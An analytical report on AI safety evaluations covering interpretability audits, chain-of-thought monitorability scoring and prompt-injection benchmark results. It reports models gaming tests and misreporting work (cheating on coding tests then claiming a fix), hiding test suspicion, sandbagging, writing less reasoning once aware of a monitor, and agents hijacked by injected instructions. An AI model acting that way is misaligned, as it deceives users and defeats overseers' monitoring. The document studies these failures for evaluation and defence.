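A planted flaw may be much easier to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant a flaw by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This can leave an obvious trace in the model's internal activity, which a natural flaw might not. For instance, researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret. An auditor can find the word by looking for a concept that is active just before the model answers but appears nowhere in the conversation.

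Without looking inside the model, auditors can also exploit the way a flaw was planted. The best tool in AuditBench, which prompts the model to continue raw text, worked especially well on models that had learned their flaws from documents. This is unsurprising, since continuing a document can bring out what those models learned in training.

For *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues built a set of deliberately flawed models. They conclude that how easily interpretability methods can read such a model depends strongly on how researchers trained it. A method's success rate on models made in only one way is therefore a poor guide to how well it would work on a model whose flaws are unintended.

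Sheshadri and colleagues largely accept the objection. They used several training methods for this reason, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, since nobody knows which kind is most like a future frontier model. This is sensible, but it can't fully answer the objection, because all 56 models still had narrow, planted flaws.

Another approach is to study behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and find its causes by experiment. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B explained a line of code that picks a random number from 2 to 11, but it usually gave the range as 2 to 9. The researchers suspected that the names of the code's two inputs, "max" and "min", were misleading the model. When they renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the error fell from 26 of 30 answers to 1 of 30.

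Experiments like this give questions with known answers, which the researchers used to test interpretability tools:

1. An AI agent reads the original conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt.
2. It estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour.
3. The researchers compare its estimate with what happened when they made the edit. They count a claim as true if the behaviour became at least 50 percentage points more or less common, and false if the change was 15 points or less.
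4. They repeat the test with an agent that can also use a tool to read the model's internal activity, and see whether it predicts better.

The experiment tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs), activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and natural-language autoencoders (which describe an activation in ordinary prose). All three had helped in earlier audits of planted flaws, but none improved the agent's predictions in this experiment. The result was the same for two target models and for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It also didn't change after Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings.

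This negative result is unusually credible because the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme and had helped to develop two of the three tools.

The tools often identified the relevant concepts. In the coding case, for example, a tool might report that the model was representing both the input names and the range of numbers. But to predict the effect of the edit, the agent needed to know that the names caused the wrong range. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated such a causal link for only 0.6% of claims. The agent had to guess the missing links, and the cases where a tool misled it offset the cases where a tool helped.

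The test has important limits. The agent could read the model's internal activity but not change it, because an agent allowed to intervene could more or less run the experiment and read off the answer. The result therefore doesn't count against causal methods such as steering. The information may also be present in the activations and extractable with better tools. These particular questions don't require an interpretability tool either, since anyone who can query the model can answer them by editing the prompt. The researchers reply that when a tool fails on questions whose answers they can check, they have reason to trust it less on other questions.

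Interpretability tools might still be useful for suggesting ideas that researchers then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had pointed to the cause of an odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers found that Claude Opus could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. These cases show that a tool's correct suggestion is impressive only if a reader of the transcript wouldn't have made it too. They don't prove that the tool is redundant, because there are only four of them and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

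The same experiments can also serve as training data. The researchers trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change the models' own answers, and the models got much better at it, including on types of prompt they had not seen in training. The researchers found no sign that a model has special access to its own workings, because a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well.

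### What interpretability adds to a system card

Before releasing a model, Anthropic uses interpretability mainly for questions that it can't settle by reading the model's answers. Karvonen and colleagues note that the system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 include investigations of whether a model suspects that it is being tested but doesn't say so, whether it is reasoning about how a grader will score it, and whether it has negative emotions that it doesn't express. Nobody knows the right answers to these questions, so Anthropic hedges most of its examples.

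Whether a model suspects that it is being tested matters most for judging the rest of the system card, as with Mythos 5.2's sandbox results. Anthropic can count how often a model says it suspects a test, but the count would be too low if the model sometimes suspects one without saying so.

If researchers find a feature in the model's activity that represents "this is a test", they can suppress it and run the test again. If the model then misbehaves more often, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on detecting that it was being tested.

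This check could mislead because suppression might increase misbehaviour simply by damaging the model. In AxBench, stronger steering made models worse at following instructions with every method tested. Researchers can check for this by suppressing unrelated features by the same amount. If misbehaviour rises just as much, reduced suspicion of a test probably wasn't the reason.

A developer could also test its interpretability tools on a model in which it had planted suspicions. Sheshadri and colleagues mention one such model, which Hua and colleagues built in 2025. If a company ran its tools on models like this and on similar ones without the planted suspicion, it could report rates of detection and false alarms. The tools might well do worse on suspicions that weren't planted, since planted flaws can be much easier to find, but readers of a system card would have some idea of how far to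 trust the tools. Such a test would also have been a good way to judge the interpretability part of Anthropic's retired roadmap goal.

Developers do not appear to have an agreed industry-wide score for interpretability. *SAEBench* argues against combining even its own eight metrics into one score, because people need sparse autoencoders for different purposes and any weighting would be arbitrary. A success rate from blind audits would be easier to understand, but it depends heavily on which models are audited. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools ranged from 22.2% on the hardest group of models to 51.3% on the easiest. A company that reported 25% might therefore have better tools than one that reported 50%, if it had tested them on harder models.

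## Experiments on whether written reasoning can be monitored

A model's chain of thought is much easier to inspect than its internal activity. The model writes it anyway, mostly in ordinary language, so a developer can have a second model (the monitor) read it and flag anything suspicious.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) gives two reasons to expect a model's written reasoning to be informative. First, training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a good answer, so the text should contain some of the work behind that answer. Second, the model has no incentive to hide anything in the text, but this holds only if the developer never penalises what the model writes there.

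In one of OpenAI's tests, a model given an impossible coding task wrote in its reasoning that a workaround was "arguably cheating". In another attempt at this kind of task, the model cheated on the tests with no such warning in its reasoning, then told the user that it had implemented the fix.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its answer. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. Suppose a model writes that it will delete a failing test because the test is out of date, when its actual reason is to raise its score. The reasoning is unfaithful, but a monitor can still see that the model plans to delete the test.

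Monitorability also depends on the monitor. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's tests, gives the example of faithful reasoning in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French. Guan, Wang and colleagues argue that developers mostly need monitorability, because a monitor can catch misbehaviour without a full account of its causes.

One way to test faithfulness is to edit a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into models' reasoning and paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer despite a mistake in a key step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. The models relied heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger, more capable models were less faithful on most tasks. These results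 predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to reason before answering.

### The hint experiment

Another common test checks whether a model admits to using a clue:

1. Researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is D.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
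4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

In an example with invented numbers, researchers ask a model 200 questions, each once without a hint and once with a hint toward a wrong answer. The model gives that wrong answer 20 times without the hint and 100 times with it, including the original 20, so it switched to it 80 times. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 48 of those 80 cases, the disclosure rate is 60%.

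Turpin and colleagues tested in 2023 whether models acknowledge hints in their reasoning, and Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran similar experiments on reasoning models in 2025. In both, hints could change a model's answer without the model mentioning them in its reasoning, according to *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026).

*Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were much more faithful than models without reasoning training, though the study used only one kind of hint. Another study it describes found that unfaithful reasoning was also common in natural settings.

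*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, based on experiments with small models, that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to consider option D first and then accept an argument for it. The written argument would accurately describe the model's reasoning but leave out the hint's influence. The omission still matters for monitoring, because a reader couldn't tell from the written reasoning whether the professor's opinion had swayed the model.

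### How OpenAI scores monitorability

Guan and colleagues built a set of 13 evaluations of three types, which OpenAI published in December 2025.

| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the prompt, for example by adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case | Signs that the change influenced the answer |
| Process | Set maths and physics problems with a few known routes to the solution | Signs that the model took one of those routes |
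| Outcome-property | Set tasks with a checkable result, such as impossible coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating | Signs that the model cheated |

The basic score is called g-mean²:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent cases it does not flag. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 cheating attempts and does not flag 90 of 100 honest ones, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

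Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because models cheat at different rates. If a model cheats in 1% of attempts, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate, but its g-mean² is 0.

Process tests use only the true positive rate, because a model can follow a valid method and still get the wrong answer by making an arithmetic mistake.

Intervention tests need a further adjustment because the model might have given the hinted answer even without the hint. In the invented example, the model gave that answer 100 times with the hint and 20 times without. A model's answers vary from run to run, so nobody can be sure which of the 100 the hint caused, but it must have caused at least about 80. If the monitor flags 60 of the 100, Guan and colleagues divide 60% by 80% to get an adjusted true positive rate of 75%. They cap this rate at 100%, then multiply it by √(*a* × *b*), where *a* and *b*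 are the true negative rates with and without the hint.

Fu and colleagues show that this adjustment assumes the best case for the monitor. The 75% figure is correct only if all 60 flags fell on the 80 answers caused by the hint. If 20 of them fell on the other answers, the monitor caught only 40 of the 80, or 50%. The true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 75%. Guan and colleagues derived equivalent limits in a research note in October 2026.

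The choice of limit can change the conclusion. After Fu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to disclose more about what influenced it, its score on one task rose by 12.45 points when based on the upper limit but fell by 6.22 when based on the lower limit. The two limits are closer when models rarely give the target answer without the hint, so Guan and colleagues recommend open-ended questions over multiple choice.

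### What affected the score in 2025

Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitors given only the reasoning did much better than those given only a model's actions and final answers, and monitors given everything usually did best.

Larger models can do more of their reasoning internally, so less of it appears in the text. OpenAI trained a series of models, the largest with about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. It found that a developer could often replace a large model on a low reasoning setting with a smaller one that reasoned for longer. The smaller model was slightly less capable and cost more to run, but was much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

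Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, did not seem to reduce monitorability much. In two large training runs, monitorability rose early and then mostly held steady, though it dropped considerably midway through one of them. OpenAI warned that two runs were little evidence and that larger ones might behave differently.

Some behaviour was hard to detect even then. In one set of tasks the tools were broken, and a model could misbehave by claiming it had finished. Such a lie takes little planning, so the reasoning may contain no trace of it. Asking the model a follow-up question and reading its new reasoning generally made misbehaviour easier to detect, especially when the original reasoning was short.

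### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, a review of that earlier OpenAI model's system card, describes the model's monitorability as mostly similar to that of past models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability. On average, Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

Most of the gap arose because Astra's reasoning was often short, sometimes empty, and left out evidence that the monitor needed. The gap narrowed but did not close when OpenAI compared longer passages of similar length. In the medical test, for instance, the patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that appeared independent of that opinion.

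The type of monitor OpenAI uses in practice, which sees both reasoning and actions, generally did worse on Astra than on Sol. A monitor that saw only actions did better on Astra, but in one test this was partly because Astra was worse at hiding a violation it had been told to commit.

OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute also measured two abilities that could make monitoring harder. One is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. The other is how much a model can do without written reasoning, which the institute measured by how long people take to solve the maths problems that the model solves half the time.

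| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AI Security Institute) | 48% | 93% |
| Maths without written reasoning (AI Security Institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

These are large changes. No frontier model scored above 15.4% in OpenAI's earlier study, *Reasoning models chain of thought controllability*. The maths figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. The institute did not test whether Astra evades monitors.

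Controllability is also an imperfect guide to monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the instruction the model had to follow and the monitorability test the researchers used.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the company told Astra to avoid detection. However, the lower scores on the standard tests came without any such instruction. In another test, Astra wrote much less reasoning once it had information about the monitor, though nobody had asked it to hide anything. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every case.

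Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is hard to detect from a model's actions because a deliberate mistake can look the same as an accidental one. OpenAI writes that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Covert sandbagging would undermine tests of dangerous capabilities, which assume that the model is performing as well as it can.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs for a hard task inside ordinary, unrelated text. The company infers that the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no written reasoning. A LessWrong post, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, says the claim that Astra lacks this ability is unjustified. Even if OpenAI is right, the maths result suggests that the range of tasks a model can do without writing anything down is growing quickly.

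The cause of the decline is unclear. Controllability rose during Astra's reinforcement learning, a pattern OpenAI had not seen in earlier models. The company is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the reasoning directly, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture did not cause the rise.

Outsiders have focused on Astra's architecture. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The experts Fortune quotes feared that other companies would take the design further, until no one could read a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

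OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was better behaved than Sol, and it sees monitoring as a second layer of protection. It says it will not let monitoring get worse "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It gave no figure for that limit, so outsiders can't tell how close Astra is to it.

### Comparing Anthropic and Google

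Anthropic describes a similar problem in its June card, writing that Mythos 5 often suspects it is being tested or reasons about how a grader will score it, but does not always write this down. OpenAI's measure of reasoning about grading would miss the unwritten cases because it counts only written reasoning.

Google's assessment that Gemini 4 Argon can often evade a monitor when motivated is similar to OpenAI's view of Astra. By contrast, in a 2025 stress test of Gemini 2.5 Pro summarised in *AI Safety at the Frontier*, monitors caught more than 95% of cases on science questions, even when an automated attacker helped the model disguise its reasoning. The tests differ, so comparing them doesn't measure a decline in how well monitoring works.

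No common score allows a fair ranking of the three companies. When Guan and colleagues compared models in 2025, they left out the Claude 4 series and Gemini 2.5 and 3 because outside users could see only summaries of those models' reasoning. Of the models they tested, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the least monitorable reasoning. But all the monitors were OpenAI models, which might read the reasoning of other OpenAI models more easily. In April 2026 OpenAI released some of the tests and the code for the score, so Anthropic and Google could now run them on full reasoning and publish the results.

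### How training can spoil the evidence

Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If the second is easier to learn, the model will keep cheating, and a monitor that reads its reasoning will lose its best evidence. Fu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which found that training against such a monitor could encourage models to conceal their cheating.

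Guan and colleagues deliberately reduced one model's monitorability by rewarding it for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Monitorability dropped sharply, mainly because the model wrote much less, and later it sometimes wrote only a filler word such as "Weasel". They penalised a second model for mentioning three specific topics. Only one of the 13 evaluations showed a decline, and it was small, so a developer that ran just a few tests could easily miss the damage from narrow penalties like this.

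Training can also put indirect pressure on the written reasoning. A penalty for long reasoning encourages a model to leave things out, and training on the final answer can affect the style of the reasoning that precedes it.

OpenAI says it doesn't directly reward the style or content of reasoning during reinforcement learning. In December 2025 Anthropic added a note to its Claude Opus 4.5 system card clarifying that it had continued not to train on the model's chain of thought. It is unclear whether Google DeepMind makes a similar promise.

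A developer can break such a rule by accident. OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders could see models' reasoning during training, and argued that this did not seem to have had much effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* replies that an effect too weak for OpenAI to notice in the graders could still have seriously damaged monitorability. The review explains that the amount of training may have been so large that even 0.015% of it would exceed what researchers used in almost any experiment on this kind of damage. OpenAI left the amount out of its report because it is commercially sensitive.

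Fu and colleagues tried training models to be more open about their reasoning. They used three methods, including rewards from a model that judged the reasoning, and monitorability scores generally rose. A model trained with such rewards might just learn to write whatever the judge scores highly, so the researchers checked the results with several monitors. This makes it less likely that the gains came from tailoring the reasoning to a single monitor.

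## Attack tests for prompt injection

Prompt injection is easier to score than monitorability, because a successful attack ends in an action that a tester can check. In the hotel example, the agent either forwards the user's emails to a stranger or doesn't. Success rates for attacks on the most resistant models fell substantially between late 2025 and late 2026. The tests also changed, so it is hard to tell how much of that fall came from better models.

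### How a test works

To set up a test, the tester makes five choices:

1. **Scenario.** The tester gives an agent some tools and an ordinary task, and decides where the hidden instruction will appear, such as in a web page, an email or a shared document.
2. **Attacker's goal.** This is the action the attacker wants, such as sending private files to an outside address.
3. **Attacks.** The tester can use a fixed list, or let people or software write new attacks.
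4. **Number of attempts.** The attacker gets one or more tries at each scenario.
5. **Judge.** A person, a language model or a simple program decides whether the attack worked.

An attack's success rate can depend more on the test scenario than on the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted every attack in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Testers also decide whether the agent is certain to encounter the attack. In its browser test, Anthropic keeps only environments in which the model always sees the hidden instruction. This gives a higher success rate than ordinary browsing would, because many agents would never open the malicious page.

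Attackers' goals also differ in difficulty. An agent that would add an odd sentence to a summary might still refuse to transfer money, so counting both in a test will give more successes than counting only the transfer.

Some prompt injections hide text where a person wouldn't notice it, some imitate a message from the user or the developer, and others present the harmful action as a necessary step in the task. A tester who keeps only attacks that have already worked on other models will measure a higher attack success rate than one who uses every attack submitted.

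The judge has to settle borderline cases. Suppose an agent writes the email to the stranger but asks the user before sending it. A judge who looks for any sign that the agent obeyed would count the attack as a success, while a program that checks the outbox would not. Anthropic uses this kind of program in its browser test, which makes the result easy to reproduce but could miss partial successes.

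An attack's success rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by attempt or by scenario. If an attacker makes 200 attempts at each of 10 scenarios and succeeds once in each, the success rate is 0.5% by attempt and 100% by scenario.

### From one attempt to a hundred

In November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5, the attack success rate rose with the number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, the rate was 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

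The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, predicts higher rates:

| Attempts | Prediction if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1 − 0.953^10 = 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 1 − 0.953^100 = 99% | 63.0% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios resist every attack and that each attempt on the rest succeeds 7.5% of the time. The average success rate would then be 4.7% for one attempt (0.63 × 7.5%), 34% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. These hypothetical numbers match the measured figures almost exactly, though other splits would also fit. Similarity among the attacks could have a similar effect, since an attack that closely resembles a failed one will probably fail too.

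Because difficulty is uneven, the 63% average can misstate the risk to a particular customer. Under this split, a customer whose work resembles the resistant scenarios would be safe from these attacks, while one whose work resembles the others would almost certainly suffer a successful attack within a hundred attempts.

A later test shows the same pattern more starkly. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Claude Opus 5 in graphical computer use succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 of 2,800. All of the successes were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 7.5% of attempts worked.

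### Public contests and the benchmarks built from them

Gray Swan gets many of its attacks from public contests in which people compete to make AI agents break their rules. Contests bring in far more ideas than a company's own staff could produce. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes one in which participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents. More than 60,000 of the attacks (about 3%) succeeded, yet nearly all the agents broke their rules in most of the tests within 10 to 100 attempts. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

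The organisers turned successful attacks from that contest into the Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which Anthropic used for several Claude models. Anthropic began using a new benchmark with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026 and has since stopped reporting ART results. It says Claude models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases, so ART could no longer distinguish one model from the next.

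That is a good reason to change tests, but it means the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. Opus 4.5's 33.6% within ten attempts and Opus 5's 2.0% within fifteen come from different benchmarks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much Claude improved.

The replacement is called the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark. Gray Swan, the British and US government testing bodies and several developers, including Anthropic, built it together. It builds on a contest that Dziemian and colleagues described in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (2026), with 28 new scenarios in coding, computer use and other tool use. The attacker always aims to cause irreversible harm, such as stealing private data, destroying data, compromising a system or making a payment the user didn't intend. The builders removed duplicates from the contestants' attacks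 and chose 1,130 that worked well across different models.

The results below are from the Opus 5 system card, except for Fable 5's result, which is from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
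| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against Sol. One attempt was therefore more likely to succeed against Sol than fifteen were against Opus 5. OpenAI made almost no progress on this benchmark between GPT-5.5 and Sol, and its less capable models, Terra and Luna, did worse than Sol.

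Anthropic ran and published this comparison, so the results for rival models come from a competitor. Some conditions put Anthropic's own models at a disadvantage. It tested Claude without the extra safeguards that customers get, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. It also warned that the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't comparable, because contestants had developed their attacks partly against that model. An eightfold lead over the best rival is too large to be explained by small differences in setup.

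Familiarity with the attacks could still explain some of the lead. A developer that helps to build a benchmark may train on similar attacks, even if it leaves out the test itself. Anthropic says it never used its browser environments in training, but it does not say the same in its description of the IPI benchmark. OpenAI, Google or Gray Swan could show whether the lead holds by publishing their own results on new attacks.

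The 2.0% also comes from only 28 scenarios. If it is an average over all of them, one weak scenario could account for it. If attacks had a 5.6% chance of success per attempt in that scenario and never succeeded in the other 27, the average would be 0.2% for one attempt and 2.1% within fifteen attempts, very close to what Anthropic reported. Alternatively, many scenarios might each have a slight weakness. Results for each scenario would show which is the case, and Gray Swan could publish them without revealing the attacks.

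### Attackers who adapt

The IPI benchmark uses a fixed list of attacks, so developers can adapt their defences to it, but attackers in real use can adapt to those defences in turn. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with attacks tailored to each one, using both automated search and people. The original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks broke most of the 12 more than 90% of the time.

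Anthropic cites this paper and warns that fixed lists of attacks can give "a false sense of security", so it also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool whose automated attackers improve through search, reinforcement learning and suggestions from people. In Anthropic's tests of coding and computer use, Shade gets 200 attempts at each scenario, while a separate browser test allows ten.

The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack, first without extra safeguards and then with them. All the models used extended thinking, so they reasoned at length before acting. For coding and computer use, the safeguards are probes, which check the results of the model's tool calls for hidden instructions before the model acts on them. For browser use, the safeguard is "auto mode", which combines probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

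| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14) | Browser (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23, then 15 | 7, then 8 | 81, then 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7, then 5 | 4, then 4 | 9, then 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 8, then 11 | 4, then 3 | 71, then 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13, then 4 | 1, then 1 | 11, then 0 |

The ranking of the models changes from test to test. Mythos 5 was almost as resistant as Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark, but in browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 71 scenarios against Mythos 5 and 11 against Opus 5. Sonnet 5 was less resistant than both on the IPI benchmark but had the best results in the coding and browser tests. A company choosing a model for an agent therefore needs results for the kind of work the agent will do.

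Mythos 5's coding result suggests how noisy these counts are. Attacks succeeded in 8 scenarios with the probes off and 11 with them on, though the share of attempts that succeeded fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%. Probes that look for injected instructions shouldn't help an attacker, so the increase in scenarios is probably chance.

Anthropic trained the coding attacker on the test scenarios against earlier models, then used it on the new ones, so it was less adapted to the new models. A new model may resist the attacker because it is more robust, or because the attacker had learned the earlier models' weaknesses. An attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have broken more than 13 scenarios.

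Anthropic calls its setup "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many tries. Real attackers usually don't know exactly how their target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This argument is reasonable for an agent a company has built for its own use, but much weaker for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription, practise on their own account and publish only the attack that works.

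Live contests resemble this threat more closely because people attack the newest model directly. Anthropic included results from one in earlier system cards. When it released Opus 5, it was still setting up the contest for that model and promised to add the results later.

### Did Claude improve steadily?

Adaptive tests are also hard to compare over time, because the attacker may improve along with the model. VentureBeat reported that in the February graphical test of Opus 4.6, the attack success rate was 78.6% within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages correspond to 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in July. If the scenarios were the same, the number in which attacks succeeded without safeguards fell from 11 for Opus 4.6 to 7 for Opus 4.8 and 1 for Opus 5, which is a large improvement unless the February attacker was stronger.

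In the coding tests, by contrast, results got worse at first. Attacks had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 but succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8, a later model. Anthropic may have used harder scenarios or a stronger attacker for Opus 4.8, but the model also seems to have been weaker in some respects. The personal blog cozypet reports that, according to the system card, Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it acted as an agent, including against prompt injection.

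Anthropic's claims for Opus 5 rest mainly on comparisons with Opus 4.8. In coding, the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. But Sonnet 5, released a month before Opus 5, had already reached 0.31%, so Opus 5 largely returned the Opus line to the level of Anthropic's other recent models.

### No successes in 129 browser scenarios

The most widely noticed result was that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder said in its headline that the model "may have solved" prompt injection in the browser, but explained in the article that this result applies only with auto mode on.

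Auto mode reduced the attack success rate much more than the change of model did. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. With auto mode, one of 1,290 attempts succeeded (0.08%), a reduction by a factor of about 400. Replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5, without safeguards, reduced the rate by a factor of about 8.5. No attempts against Opus 5 succeeded with auto mode on.

A result of zero also doesn't rule out all risk. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks and about 2.3% of all such tasks were vulnerable, a test would still find none of them one time in twenty. Anthropic chose the scenarios by hand, so 2.3% isn't strictly an upper limit on the share of vulnerable tasks in ordinary use.

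Claude Cowork always runs probes, but auto mode is optional, so some customers use probes alone. Anthropic reports test results for Cowork with no safeguards and with auto mode, but not with probes alone. Customers who leave auto mode off can tell only that their risk is probably between 0% and 3.7% on tasks like these.

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that an attacker has to beat two layers, one that checks what comes in and one that checks what the agent tries to do. Anthropic says the layers fail independently, which it could test by reporting how many attacks get past each layer alone and how many get past both. The experience of Nasr and colleagues suggests trying attacks written specifically to beat both layers together. Anthropic describes the browser test as adaptive and says the attacks came from professional red-teamers, but it doesn't explain whether they revised attacks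 that auto mode had blocked.

### The models released since September

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and called it "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection" in the launch post, as quoted in BusinessToday's *Anthropic introduces Claude Opus 5.5, its new lower cost AI model*. In the system card, Anthropic writes that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every reported prompt-injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than previous ones to follow some malicious instructions.

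Both statements can be true, because an average can improve while resistance to one kind of attack gets worse. The warning may be more useful than the score to someone deploying the model, since it identifies something to guard against. Anthropic deserves credit for including the warning in the card's summary, but a customer who relied on the quoted sentence from the launch post would not know about it.

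Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work, followed in October. In adaptive tests of coding and computer use, it was about as resistant to prompt injection as Anthropic's frontier models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). On a separate Gray Swan benchmark, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly because of attacks in graphical computer use. Opus 4.6 was also weakest in that setting.

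The gap matters because companies tend to give routine jobs to cheap models. A firm might use Opus 5.5 to write software and Haiku 5.5 to sort thousands of incoming emails, any of which could come from an attacker. The best model's published score would be a poor guide to the security of the agent most exposed to attack. OpenAI's models show a similar gap, with attacks succeeding more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol.

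As described earlier, the November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, produce statements that they suspect a test more often than other recent Claude models do. Suspicion is useful against prompt injection, since a good agent should distrust an unexpected instruction in a web page. But if a model resists partly because the whole scenario looks artificial, it may be easier to fool in a real inbox. Testers could check this by planting the same attacks in copies of real working environments and comparing the attacks' success rates with those in the original tests.

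### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI and Google are less specific about prompt injection than Anthropic. In February, VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer publishing prompt injection results broken down by type of environment, number of attempts and safeguards. Google's statement that Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks "in most test scenarios" could mean 51% of them or 99%. It also omits how many attempts the attackers had.

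According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That is more candid than claiming near-immunity, but customers can't use it to compare OpenAI's models with each other or with other developers' models. The rates for GPT-5.5 and the three GPT-5.6 models in the table above come from Anthropic.

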